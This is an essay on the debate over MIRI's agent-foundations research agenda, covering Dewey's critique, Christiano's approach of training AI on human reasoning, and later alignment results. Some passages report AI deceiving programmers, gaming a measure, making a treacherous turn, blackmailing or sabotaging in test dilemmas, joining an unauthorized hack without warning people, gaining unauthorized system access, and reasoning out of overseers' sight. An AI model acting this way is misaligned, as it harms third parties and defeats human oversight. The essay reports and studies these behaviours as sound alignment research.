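When MIRI held its annual fundraiser that autumn, people on an effective altruism forum began to argue about what the review meant. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said the review was mainly about whether the agenda was useful for aligning AI and whether MIRI had made good progress on it. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had left out the paper on the grain of truth problem, the only one MIRI had sent that was written for academics. Gregory Lewis replied that the verdict was more broadly negative than Bensinger suggested, because Open Philanthropy had judged against MIRI on both questions.

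Lewis was more worried about the quality of the work than its relevance, since he thought it was good to have people trying different approaches to such an obscure problem. He found the graduate student comparison harsh, given how the papers were selected. But he struggled to imagine a fairer evaluation than one that included outside experts, 100 hours of Dewey's time, and two people (Dewey and Christiano) who had previously worked with MIRI. If even they couldn't see the value of the research, he thought the most likely explanation was that it wasn't very good.

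Soares answered that the reviewers had mostly judged the easy part. The proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week. He was impressed instead that Garrabrant had separated the two papers' problems and noticed that their simplest solutions conflicted. It is hard to judge afterward how difficult a question was to find, so his complaint about the reviews is fair. But MIRI's choice of papers was also at fault, because neither was a good way to show what Garrabrant had noticed.

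Soares also thought there had been a misunderstanding. He had meant to tell Open Philanthropy that the papers themselves were weak evidence of what MIRI could do. He believed Open Philanthropy's staff had taken him to mean only that the external reviews would be weak evidence, and had therefore still given a lot of weight to the advisors' reviews of the same papers.

Lewis had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would not be more favorable. He lost, and Shulman had him give the money to MIRI.

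Owen Cotton-Barratt agreed with parts of the review but still donated to MIRI, as he explained in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016). MIRI's agenda hadn't convinced him, but neither had anyone else's, and he wanted people to pursue several. Other approaches to AI safety were growing quickly and were short of people rather than money, while MIRI had just missed its fundraising target. He guessed that this made a donation to MIRI go perhaps 5 to 20 times further, though he was very unsure. This is a good argument for a small donor even if the reviewers were right.

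He did think Open Philanthropy was wrong about MIRI's progress, and called the graduate student comparison "bemusingly unfair". He valued turning vague problems into mathematical ones, which might then not be hard to solve. He could believe that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented mathematics doctoral students at Oxford, but thought Open Philanthropy's wording suggested a much lower standard.

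One commenter took the comparison to mean that Open Philanthropy had counted papers. Steinhardt, one of the reviewers, said this was definitely not how they had worked. He quoted external reviewers who had asked whether MIRI's definitions were the right ones and whether its theorems meant what MIRI said they did. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the reviewers had paid real attention to theory-building and removed a phrase of his that had encouraged the misreading.

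By the end, Cotton-Barratt and Open Philanthropy disagreed about what to conclude when a group can't explain clearly why its work matters. Cotton-Barratt gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, but he thought Open Philanthropy was more inclined to think there might not be much to explain. He gave MIRI this benefit partly because its researchers had repeatedly failed to convey an idea to him and then succeeded more than a year later, and he had come to see how decision theory could matter for AI safety after thinking it pretty irrelevant. But he admitted that a failed explanation should lower one's confidence somewhat, because natural, correct ideas tend to be easier to explain.

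In its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy gave only general conclusions about the agenda and promised the details later, so in 2016 donors could read the reviews of three papers but not the full case against the research program.

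## Why did Daniel Dewey doubt that the agenda would apply to real AI systems?

Dewey gave the missing details in July 2017 in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, a post on an effective altruism forum. He had shown a first version to colleagues, the technical advisors and MIRI's staff. Their comments, some of which contradicted each other, convinced him that some of it was very likely mistaken, though he couldn't tell which parts. He decided against a long revision because he wanted people outside that group to have a clear statement of his views that they could correct.

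Dewey agreed with MIRI that advanced AI would have a huge impact, that people would at some point lose the ability to intervene with certain systems, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also thought people should be very worried about an advanced system unless they had a description of what it was doing that made them confident in it. He could see the appeal of basic science here, because Faraday, Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing had all worked on things that lacked a satisfying explanation and found important truths that would have been hard to predict. Basic science can also give engineers a language for stating guarantees and help them design better tests.

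These concessions are a little weaker than MIRI's basic case for HRAD. Dewey granted that some mistakes would be catastrophic, while MIRI argued that even minor ones probably would be. He wanted some description that would justify confidence, but he didn't think HRAD was likely to produce it. He wasn't sure how much MIRI disagreed with him about that. He suspected that the main disagreement might be about whether any other research could produce such a description.

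### Four doubts about complete axiomatic descriptions

Dewey understood HRAD as a search for a complete axiomatic description of each aspect of reasoning, using axioms that are desirable in themselves or have desirable consequences. The three conditions for inductive coherence are a rough example. Garrabrant and colleagues chose them because a good reasoner ought to meet them, whether or not any useful program does. The conditions aren't complete, since they allow silly probabilities for the digits of pi. Ideally, the finished descriptions would fit together into something like an improved AIXI, along with an explanation of why no other description is as satisfying.

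Dewey's main concern was that he could not find a single case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it, or to design a system that avoided one. Solomonoff induction and AIXI, both very close to HRAD, were by then 53 and 17 years old, and neither seemed to apply to real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, and he thought logical uncertainty might become one too, but MIRI was promising much more than that. He acknowledged that perhaps not enough people had tried. He said a serious attempt would be very informative and was the thing most likely to raise his opinion of HRAD.

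A defender of MIRI could reply that MIRI itself considered AIXI and Solomonoff induction defective, so their record is weak evidence about better descriptions. That is fair, but MIRI mostly objected to what these idealized descriptions leave out, and adding the missing parts would not by itself make them easier to connect to a working program.

Dewey also thought it would be extremely difficult to relate the leading AI systems of 2017 to descriptions of this kind. He based this on his knowledge of the literature and on conversations with researchers, very few of whom thought this kind of theory was promising. Attempts to describe modern machine learning this way had generally added less to understanding than other theoretical and experimental work had. This doubt depends heavily on expert opinion, so it overlaps with his later argument about HRAD's lack of advocates.

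Dewey's third doubt was that engineers would have to approximate an ideal that takes too much computation to run. He thought they might find no satisfying way to do this, or might lose most of the properties that made the axioms attractive. He said he hadn't gathered evidence on this question, but *Inductive Coherence* provides some. Its program is so slow that any usable version would have to stop at a very early stage, and the theorem guarantees nothing about early stages.

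As Shannon's method for chess shows, a program that searches only part of the tree of moves can play extremely well without a guarantee of perfect play. Losing a chess game does little harm, and the designers can count the losses to see how good the approximation is. MIRI wanted grounds for confidence in a system before the system made its first serious mistake, so losing a guarantee matters much more in that case.

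Finally, Dewey worried that HRAD's concepts would not match the way early advanced systems worked. His example was a recurrent neural network, a program that reads its input step by step and carries forward a summary of it. A network that learns to predict its next input could, in theory, be described as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but Dewey thought the description might be useless for understanding how the network works or how it might fail. The network consists of a great many numbers that training adjusts a little at a time, and nobody can point to anything in it like the weighted list of programs in Solomonoff's predictor. An engineer who knows that both predict well still doesn't know which inputs the network will get wrong.

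MIRI had answered a similar worry in 2016, in comments that Open Philanthropy published. It said the systems it had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do. This answer makes HRAD's assumptions easier to accept, but it also strengthens Dewey's last doubt, because logic only loosely describes how people think and isn't much use for predicting which mistakes a particular person will make.

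Dewey presented his worries about approximation and mismatched concepts only as plausible, so his doubt depended mostly on the record and on the difficulty of relating such descriptions to current systems. He concluded that HRAD was unlikely to apply well to advanced AI, especially if advanced AI arrived soon and therefore resembled the machine learning of the time. Much of his remaining hope for HRAD came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different, and he did not know how to get much evidence about that. This is awkward for a funder because HRAD would matter most if advanced AI looked different, which is also when today's systems are least useful for testing it.

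### The shortage of advocates

Dewey next argued that HRAD had won fewer strong supporters among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising. He took this as evidence that HRAD was less likely to be good basic science, which outsiders should be able to recognize even when its style is unfamiliar. He also took it as evidence that HRAD was less likely to apply to systems like those of 2017, since researchers would have found it more interesting if it did.

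Dewey accepted that some of the lack of interest arose because MIRI was outside academia and wrote in a way that academics found strange, but he had two reasons to think this didn't explain most of it. First, the 2016 reviewers had generally described the papers thoughtfully and, as far as he could tell, accurately, and some had been impressed by Fallenstein and Kumar's work. He would have expected prejudiced or confused reviewers to be more dismissive. Second, AI researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, had made value alignment a central theme of his work, and researchers at CHAI, his center in Berkeley, were publishing papers on how to specify values and make systems tolerate errors.

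The comparison with MIRI's other topics is the better of the two reasons, because the same unusual organization had proposed all of them. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a researcher who already trains systems with rewards can easily start asking whether the rewards are the right ones, while few AI researchers have a project that leads naturally to Löb's theorem.

Dewey somewhat overstated how accurate the reviews were. One external reviewer misread the aim of *Inductive Coherence*, and another misread the main theorem of *Asymptotic Convergence*. These mistakes suggest that communication was a bigger problem than he acknowledged, though they don't discredit the reviews.

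One commenter, who had spent four years in machine learning, thought the field's reaction to HRAD was not very informative because most people weren't aware of the work. Rice and Manheim (2022) later made a similar observation in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, writing that no academic discipline had embraced the work or fully evaluated it. We can't learn much from the lack of support for HRAD if few researchers had examined it.

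Dewey himself supplied the best counterexample, MIRI's decision theory, which he admired even though it had also won fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would have expected. In that case he did blame social dynamics and poor communication, because he trusted the few philosophers who had studied the work and he had not come across good objections to it.

Dewey did not make the same excuse for the rest of HRAD because he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied it closely and come away impressed. The technical advisors who had studied it were unimpressed, and he called their assessment probably the biggest single piece of evidence for this part of his case.

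This position is consistent, but it means the argument depends almost entirely on four advisors. Dewey was willing to discount a whole profession's indifference when a few careful readers disagreed with it, so the indifference of AI researchers can't count for much either. Dai's worry about the advisors' shared outlook therefore applies to this argument as well as to the grant.

### What Dewey's percentages measured

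Dewey gave rough numbers for his views, two of them with question marks. Each number is his credence, or degree of belief, in a different claim, so they are easy to misread.

| Credence | Claim |
|---|---|
| About 25% | HRAD will be applicable to advanced AI systems |
| About 20% | If HRAD matured and people did relatively little other alignment research, it would significantly help researchers build aligned systems around the time advanced AI becomes possible |
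| About 75% | Other research, especially training AI systems to reason as people do, looks more promising than HRAD |
| About 10% | If HRAD matured, it would significantly help researchers build aligned systems, allowing for the other research |

He reached the 20 percent figure by considering his doubts about applicability together with the shortage of advocates. If we treat the shortage as new evidence that lowered his estimate from 25 percent to 20, he thought it was three-quarters as likely if HRAD applied as if it didn't, which makes it weak evidence. For example, if HRAD applied in 25 of 100 possible worlds, it might lack advocates in 60 percent of those and in 80 percent of the other 75. It would then lack advocates in 15 worlds where it applied and 60 where it didn't, so it would apply in 15 of the 75 worlds without advocates, or 20 percent.

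Even that drop probably overstates the effect of the advisors' opinions. Some of it should come from the change of claim, since significant help is a stronger claim than applicability. Dewey may have already allowed for the advisors' opinions in his 25 percent. If he hadn't, the evidence he called his biggest hardly changed his estimate.

The estimate can fall from 20 percent to 10, rather than to 5, because HRAD could still help when other research is more promising. In 100 imaginary worlds where HRAD matures, it would help in 20 if little else were done. Other research has a 75 percent chance of looking more promising, so if that is unrelated to whether HRAD would help, it would look more promising in 15 of the 20. For the total to reach 10, HRAD would have to make a significant difference in 5 of those 15, as well as in the remaining 5.

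The two questions were probably related, though. Dewey thought HRAD was most likely to apply if advanced AI turned out to be unlike machine learning, and he liked the main alternative partly because it suited machine learning. HRAD would therefore tend to be useful in the same cases where the alternative had trouble, which would also push the figure above 5 percent. Dewey didn't explain how he got to 10 percent, and he probably arrived at all these numbers by judgment.

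Dewey's 10 percent was the chance that MIRI's research would pay off if HRAD had already reached "a high level of maturity". If there were an even chance of that happening in time, the overall chance of a payoff would be 5 percent. Rice and Manheim found a similar assumption in his argument, that the work will be irrelevant if someone builds very advanced AI before HRAD succeeds.

Dewey's 10 percent credence also partly reflected deference to MIRI's staff. He considered them thoughtful and dedicated, with a good record of thinking about AI risk, and he said their optimism significantly raised the lowest credence he was willing to have. He thought it would be wrong to give only about a 1 percent chance that their views were closer to the truth than his.

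Dewey called 10 percent the figure that mattered for decisions, and it was high enough to make him "excited to support at least some HRAD work". Other funders and researchers were likely to neglect HRAD, and MIRI could expand it with money alone, whereas other technical safety projects also took up a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time. But he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks, and HRAD attracted few such people. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to keep producing evidence about whether HRAD would apply, so he was ambivalent about funding MIRI's growth.

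One commenter objected that if a line of research had a 10 percent chance of being instrumental in avoiding an existential catastrophe, they would want as many people as were available working on it. The objection has some force, but it doesn't account for the assumption of maturity or the other work those people could do. If Dewey was right that other research was more promising, a researcher who could do either would usually do more good by choosing the other research.

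### Soares on Bayes and AIXI

In the discussion under the essay, Soares replied that Dewey's point about the lack of precedents seemed reasonable in general. He thought AIXI had had little influence partly because AI researchers were already using the ideas it combined, so putting them together didn't add very much. Those ideas included the complexity penalty, which favors simple hypotheses, as Solomonoff's weights do, and the kind of tree search that chess programs use.

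He preferred to compare HRAD with the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Bayesian justifications are useful in machine learning, and he expected a good formal model of reasoning under logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

A Bayesian justification can show what a standard technique assumes. Engineers who fit a model to data often add a penalty for large values to keep the model from fitting noise. Suppose the only evidence about an unknown quantity *w* is one measurement of 10. With a penalty of 4*w*², the engineer looks for the value that minimizes (10 − *w*)² + 4*w*², which is 2. Someone using Bayes' rule would also estimate 2 if they started with a bell-shaped distribution for *w*, centered on zero with a variance of 1, and knew that the measurement error had a bell-shaped distribution with a variance of 4. The penalty is therefore equivalent to an assumption about *w*, and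 the engineer can ask whether that assumption is reasonable.

This is a good example of basic theory helping with practical work, but it only partly answers Dewey. Bayes' rule explains one part of the method and doesn't describe a whole AI system. The engineer also wrote the penalty down as a formula, so the theory has something definite to explain. The theory is much less useful for explaining what a large network has learned from its data. Soares wasn't sure whether he and Dewey had misunderstood each other about what counts as a basic insight, or disagreed about how useful principled justifications are when designing reliable systems.

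His explanation of AIXI also raises a small problem for MIRI. If combining known ideas added so little, a complete description of an ideal agent may not be worth much as a whole. HRAD's value would then have to come from its missing parts, such as a theory of logical uncertainty, and researchers could judge each part separately.

Soares also thought that basic theory must be able to help with AI, because the work of Bayes and of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect, already applied to it. People were still arguing about this in August 2026, in the discussion of a retrospective on AI alignment called *What just happened*. One commenter thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Another replied that people could have said the same about physics before Newton and about life before Darwin. That is true, and the examples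 show that simple theories can come as a surprise, but they leave out everyone who looked for one and failed.

### Which failures would HRAD prevent?

Dewey had come to think that looking for specific kinds of failure was the wrong way to understand HRAD, so he was surprised when Soares said that MIRI had some in mind. Dewey asked for an example or two of failures that some HRAD topic would address, and pointed out that Soares's explanation of logical uncertainty didn't seem to involve any.

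In reply, Soares listed three kinds of failure that influenced all of MIRI's research decisions:

- A system may look for extreme solutions that its designers never considered.
- It may pursue a measure that matches their intentions while the system is weak and stops matching them once it is more capable. For example, high customer ratings may be a good sign of good service until the system learns to edit the ratings.
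- It may have a reason to mislead its programmers, if their false beliefs would help it score better.

He expected HRAD to help "in a gestalt way" with many failures at once. For instance, if researchers understood how to reason about what would happen under different choices, they would understand the first very capable AI systems better in general, and so have a better chance of dealing with deception, unstable goals and other problems. He added that MIRI would have chosen different research if it had expected very different failures.

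Rice and Manheim later sorted the arguments for HRAD into categories that help explain why this exchange didn't get further. They quoted Soares's answer as an example of the case for "deconfusion", the view that researchers must become less confused about reasoning and agency before they can hope to align AI. They treated Dewey's essay as an objection to a more ambitious case, in which HRAD produces a theory precise enough for someone to build an agent from the ground up. Dewey doubted that a finished theory would apply to real systems, while Soares defended research that might be worthwhile even without such a theory.

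The case for deconfusion avoids some of Dewey's objections, since people can learn from a theory without running an approximation of it. But it also makes HRAD harder to evaluate. If a result helps a little with many failures but isn't tied to any one of them, a funder can't check whether it worked by looking at a single failure. Dewey's question about the record still applies, because researchers who were less confused about reasoning should eventually notice something about real systems that others had missed.

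### Temporal logic and AlphaGo

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, suggested a precedent from ordinary software. In a concurrent program, several processes work on the same data at once, and it is surprisingly hard to stop them from interfering with each other. Suppose an account holds $100 and two processes both read that balance. One subtracts $30 and writes back $70, then the other subtracts $50 from the $100 it read earlier and writes back $50, when the account should hold $20. If the programmer instead makes each process lock the data it needs, two processes can each hold data the other is waiting for, and both wait forever.

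Computer scientists developed temporal logic to state exactly what such programs should do over time. Sotala gave the example of requiring that any process that wants access to a resource eventually gets it. In symbols, this is □(wants → ◇has), where □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". Programmers can use requirements like this when designing and checking a program. They still have to work out the user interface and how to save memory, which the logic doesn't cover. Sotala thought a sufficiently developed HRAD might similarly provide formal requirements for part of an AI system, though he didn't think that would amount to a complete axiomatic description. Dewey called it an interesting comparison.

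Sotala's comparison is probably the most useful precedent anyone offered in 2017, because it shows formal theory preventing real failures in programs too complicated to describe completely. Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system, which must never overwrite a certain file, has a similar requirement. But while a programmer can find the line of code where a process requests a resource, nobody could find the part of a neural network that produces a decision to mislead someone, so a requirement not to mislead would be much harder to state, let alone check. The comparison therefore supports a more modest version of HRAD but does not resolve Dewey's doubt about mismatched concepts.

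After another commenter complained that HRAD researchers had no way to learn from experiments, Dewey proposed a way to get evidence. He agreed that experimental feedback was hard to get on some problems, but thought researchers could learn more about whether HRAD helped to diagnose and fix faults in AI systems. He suggested AlphaGo as a case to study because it already does something like reasoning under logical uncertainty. The rules of Go determine who would win from any position with perfect play, but working this out takes far too much computation, so AlphaGo has to estimate. Dewey thought HRAD might help people understand how such a system could fail.

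This was a fair test that required fairly few resources. Researchers could use a theory of logical uncertainty to predict which kinds of position AlphaGo would misjudge, and then check whether their predictions were better than those of people who knew only how the program was built and trained. A success would have given Dewey the precedent he couldn't find.

However, the theory that reviewers saw in 2016 wasn't ready for such a test, because inductive coherence guarantees nothing at the stages a computer can reach. To predict AlphaGo's mistakes this way, anyone would first need a theory of what a good reasoner does with limited computing power.

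## Was training AI on human reasoning a better bet?

Dewey thought that training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of was more promising than HRAD. He called this "learning to reason from humans" and drew heavily on Christiano's writing, though he meant a broader set of approaches. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, he gave 75 percent credence to the view that other research looked better than HRAD, mainly because of this approach. If it worked, he thought HRAD would have little to add. If it ran into serious problems, he would become more hopeful about HRAD but more pessimistic about technical alignment research in general.

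### Training the reasoning as well as the result

Machine learning usually trains a system on results. Suppose a company rewards a program whenever the company's reported costs fall. The program may learn to find cheaper suppliers or to hide invoices, since both bring a reward. Under Dewey's approach, people would show the program how they choose suppliers, or would review its reasoning and reject steps such as "hide this invoice until January".

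Dewey argued that a system trained on human reasoning could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It wouldn't look for bizarre extreme solutions unless people approved of looking for them. It could also learn the rules of thumb and sanity checks people rely on when they aren't sure which theory of decision-making is correct. HRAD researchers, by contrast, would have to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before anyone built the system.

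The weak point is that people sometimes approve each step of an argument and still end up somewhere terrible. Dewey's second proposal helps a little with this. He wanted systems to act more cautiously and check in with people more often when they:

- were in unfamiliar situations
- doubted that people would approve of their reasoning
- couldn't confidently predict the consequences
- were considering something that could do significant harm.

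Christiano didn't think any of this was many orders of magnitude harder than what AI systems could already learn. He would have been much more skeptical if a system had to imitate human judgment perfectly, but he argued that it didn't. Even a system with a vague understanding of people can guess that its user doesn't want to be killed. He pictured the right interpretation of human preferences surrounded by a "massive crater" of good enough ones. In his view, a system that lands anywhere in the crater will ask its user what to do and won't manipulate them, which will eventually lead it to the right interpretation.

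Christiano's view is nearly the opposite of MIRI's view that small early mistakes make a system extremely hard to align. But his argument works only if the system acts on its understanding of people, and a system can know exactly what its user wants and still pursue something else. Dewey recognized this difficulty in his reply to a commenter who asked whether powerful systems would understand human preferences by default. He said that they very likely would, and that the main problems would be motivation and reliability.

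### Early failures and Dewey's own doubts

Learning from people fitted so well with existing AI research that Dewey would have been very surprised if it didn't apply to early advanced systems. He also thought a mistake about HRAD could be corrected. If researchers did need HRAD's kind of understanding, some of the resulting problems would probably show up in earlier, weaker systems, and people working on alignment would notice.

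He admitted that this might not happen. The failures could be too rare, come too late, or not point clearly to HRAD. Some might not appear early, such as what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating.

Commenters disagreed about how much slow progress would help. One expected gradual development to provide warnings and time to test several approaches. Another replied that a misaligned system would have good reason to behave for as long as it needed people's cooperation. A third argued that a system with many rivals can't count on winning later, so it may act early despite poor odds and reveal that it is misaligned. This argument is reasonable, but a system that places enormous value on even a small chance of winning later might still wait.

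Dewey gave three reasons for not putting his credence above 75 percent. Aligning a system far more powerful than a person might be much harder with learned rules of reasoning than with formal ones. Some part of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, might be necessary for reliability, though he thought this unlikely. His arguments were also loose, and people had done little work in the area, so there were probably problems nobody had thought of.

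Christiano had a plan for training AI systems to exceed human ability. A person can spend an hour on a task and train an AI system to do it in milliseconds. If that system is aligned, it can spend an hour on a harder task and train a successor to do that one in milliseconds, and so on. One commenter suspected that errors would compound. For example, if each generation had a 1 percent chance of acquiring a serious flaw that its successors inherited, the chance of a flaw after thirty generations would be about 26 percent. The commenter saw a more modest use for the approach in building limited AI systems that could help with alignment research, including HRAD.

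### Did Christiano's approach just have fewer critics?

A commenter, apparently Wei Dai, worried that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. Christiano seemed to be the only person working on it, so critics had nobody else to argue with. Dai considered it one of the most promising approaches available but thought it was much too early to value MIRI's work less because of it.

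One of the technical advisors, apparently Steinhardt, answered that Christiano had also written far less in his own defense. The advisor had objections to Christiano's approach but thought it would probably be useful even if those objections were right. Dai replied that several people might each have found a different problem and concluded that it wasn't so bad. This is a good point, because if five readers each know of one flaw that leaves the plan with an 80 percent chance of working, and the flaws are independent, the plan's chance of working is only about 33 percent.

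Dewey agreed that Dai's worry had some merit. But he thought HRAD's advantage was mainly that its problems and their possible solutions had received more work and criticism. The gap in scrutiny was smaller for the reasons to expect each approach to help, and he found Christiano's reasons more solid, even though Christiano was the only person giving them. Dai suggested that they seemed more solid partly because nobody had yet forced Christiano to complicate them. He also noticed that Christiano seemed to have raised his own estimate of the difficulty during 2016.

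Christiano accepted Dai's basic point but said his own approach was much easier to criticize usefully because he was already writing code and pseudocode for it. He also expected MIRI's agenda to run into many of the same problems, and gave three examples.

The first was reliability. MIRI's *Logical Induction* defines reasoners called logical inductors. Like Solomonoff's predictor and machine learning, they favor hypotheses or strategies that have done well so far. A hypothesis or strategy that has always done well can still fail badly in a new situation, and a guarantee of long-run accuracy doesn't rule out one disastrous mistake. Christiano thought the promising remedies would mostly work for both agendas. Researchers might learn to look inside opaque hypotheses, search for inputs that cause failures, or let a system act only when several separately trained models agree.

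Dai drew a different conclusion from the same flaws. He thought that if Solomonoff induction is unreliable, it is probably the wrong ideal, and researchers should find a better one rather than patch it. That is a coherent reason to continue with HRAD, but Christiano's objection applied to the existing ideals, and nobody had found the better one that Dai's argument relies on.

Christiano's second example was the need to break thinking down into small steps. His plan required steps that a person could carry out, while MIRI's required steps simple enough to program explicitly, such as a single logical deduction. A person can carry out any step that simple, so he concluded that a solution to MIRI's problem would also solve his, but not the reverse. Dai never accepted this, arguing that MIRI's solution might be to search all possible actions for the one that scores highest on the agent's utility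 function, a formula for how good each outcome is. A person has no such formula to plug in. Dai seems right that Christiano's conclusion doesn't follow without a further account of human values.

Christiano's last example was the definition of what people would want after careful reflection. Critics had attacked the specific definitions he had proposed. MIRI's version, coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. Christiano thought it had escaped similar attacks by being vague, though Dai pointed out that he and others had criticized it for its vagueness.

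Christiano thought that if the two agendas shared these problems, MIRI's research might apply more widely. But he also saw this as a reason to work on the shared problems first and leave decision theory, self-reference and logical uncertainty for later. The reliability example supports this advice even if we accept all of Dai's objections, because progress on reliability would help whichever agenda turned out to be right.

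### Could a safe system keep up?

Dai's most serious objection was about competition. If the people overseeing an AI system disapprove of a powerful but dangerous technique, the system won't use it, but a rival whose overseers don't care about safety will. Dai thought Christiano's approach would always have this problem, and that anyone who called the approach promising should explain how to solve it.

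As Dai understood the plan, MIRI's system wouldn't have to match every other AI at everything if MIRI could persuade mainstream researchers to adopt the same design or gain a decisive lead in a few especially important areas. HRAD might also draw researchers away from opaque systems, which are hard to compete with safely because nobody understands them well enough to reproduce their abilities without the danger.

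Christiano replied that he wanted to compete with unsafe AI rather than rely on one project dominating the world, but that his approach didn't depend on that goal. He said a fair comparison would be of how hard it was to achieve the same goal with each approach. He was right, because Dai was requiring Christiano's system to keep up with every rival and MIRI's only to get far enough ahead.

Another commenter thought both approaches were very unlikely to solve the problem. MIRI hoped that basic insights would produce AI that was simply better, and Christiano hoped that making AI safe would barely reduce its performance. This commenter expected the performance loss to remain dauntingly large, so that a safe project could compete only if it was already ahead.

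### By 2026, companies were training on human judgment

Dewey was right that learning from people would apply to real systems. Developers now routinely train chatbots with human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers train the first model to score well with the second. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that this kind of data, from ordinary chats, made up the vast majority of the alignment training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models.

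Anthropic also trains its models on written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favors "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures", partly because rules may not cover unforeseen situations. Dewey had given much the same reason for preferring learned reasoning to HRAD.

But this is only partly the approach Dewey described. Standard human feedback grades a model's answer, not necessarily the reasoning that produced it. Companies have also greatly expanded the kind of training he wanted to move away from, which rewards a model for getting the right result, such as working code.

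Kutasov and colleagues, including former technical advisor Christopher Olah, came closer to testing his idea. They put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could protect itself or pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Then they compared several kinds of extra training. The amounts are in tokens, the word fragments that models read.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misbehavior in the dilemmas |
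|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more explicit ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Claude improved a little when shown the right action and far more when shown good reasons for it. In the advice conversations, the user had the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, yet these conversations worked as well as the largest set of examples while using about a twenty-eighth as much data. Misbehavior was 19 percent when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution.

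This is good evidence for Dewey's belief that training should cover reasoning as well as results. However, the reasons were explanations written for the user, and the experiment doesn't show that Claude used them to make its decisions. Also, people supplied the principles, but Claude wrote most of the demonstrations itself.

The training also carried over to some very different situations. In one experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but didn't reduce misbehavior in separate audits. Claude also behaved worse when the story gave the AI a different name, which suggests that some of its good behavior was tied to the character called Claude.

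*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) partly reproduced an OpenAI finding that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improves behavior on other alignment tests. The training worked on one small open model but much less well on others, perhaps because the researchers' data wasn't good enough or the newer models had less room to improve.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on larger models and on tests the agents hadn't trained against, while largely preserving general ability. They beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This supports the hope that limited AI systems could help with alignment, at least where a benchmark can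 measure the failure. It also suggests that a known fault can be fixed without making a model much less useful, but this does little to answer Dai's worry about rivals who use every dangerous technique available.

### Useful training that was not enough

None of this shows that learning from people is sufficient for alignment. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods are not sufficient on their own. They don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they call aligning superintelligent AI an unsolved problem.

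The incidents of summer 2026 were more worrying than the test scores. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents joining even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. According to an online explainer, *The Hugging Face Incident*, METR found no evidence that any of the roughly 1,200 agents involved tried to warn a person. Dewey had hoped that systems would check in with people in situations like this one, which was strange and had obvious potential for harm.

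Anthropic also had incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is a particular problem for Dewey's approach because each step can look acceptable even when the reasoning as a whole favors a particular conclusion. In one of the blackmail tests, a model described its plan as "an ethical gray area", noted that the stakes were high, and went ahead.

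People also can't approve reasoning they can't see. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. If models keep getting better at silent reasoning, overseers will have to inspect what happens inside them, which is much harder than reading and correcting written steps.

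These failures are evidence against the training that companies used, which mixed human judgment with rewards for results. They don't show how a system would behave if people had supervised its reasoning throughout. But companies have strong commercial reasons to reward results, so Dai's worry about competition may help explain why nobody has deployed a system trained that way.

By Dewey's comparison, learning from people could still have been a better bet than HRAD without solving the whole problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) wrote that he thought most current language models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. The later incidents of 2026 make it harder to accept that models are pretty well aligned when they work on their own as agents.

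Dewey's prediction that some informative failures would come early has held up well. One of METR's investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. So far Anthropic has responded with better training data, tighter security and closer study of its models' internals. That response doesn't prove HRAD was unnecessary, because Dewey also warned that early failures might not clearly show a need for it.

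## What is logical induction, and why did the grant grow in 2017?

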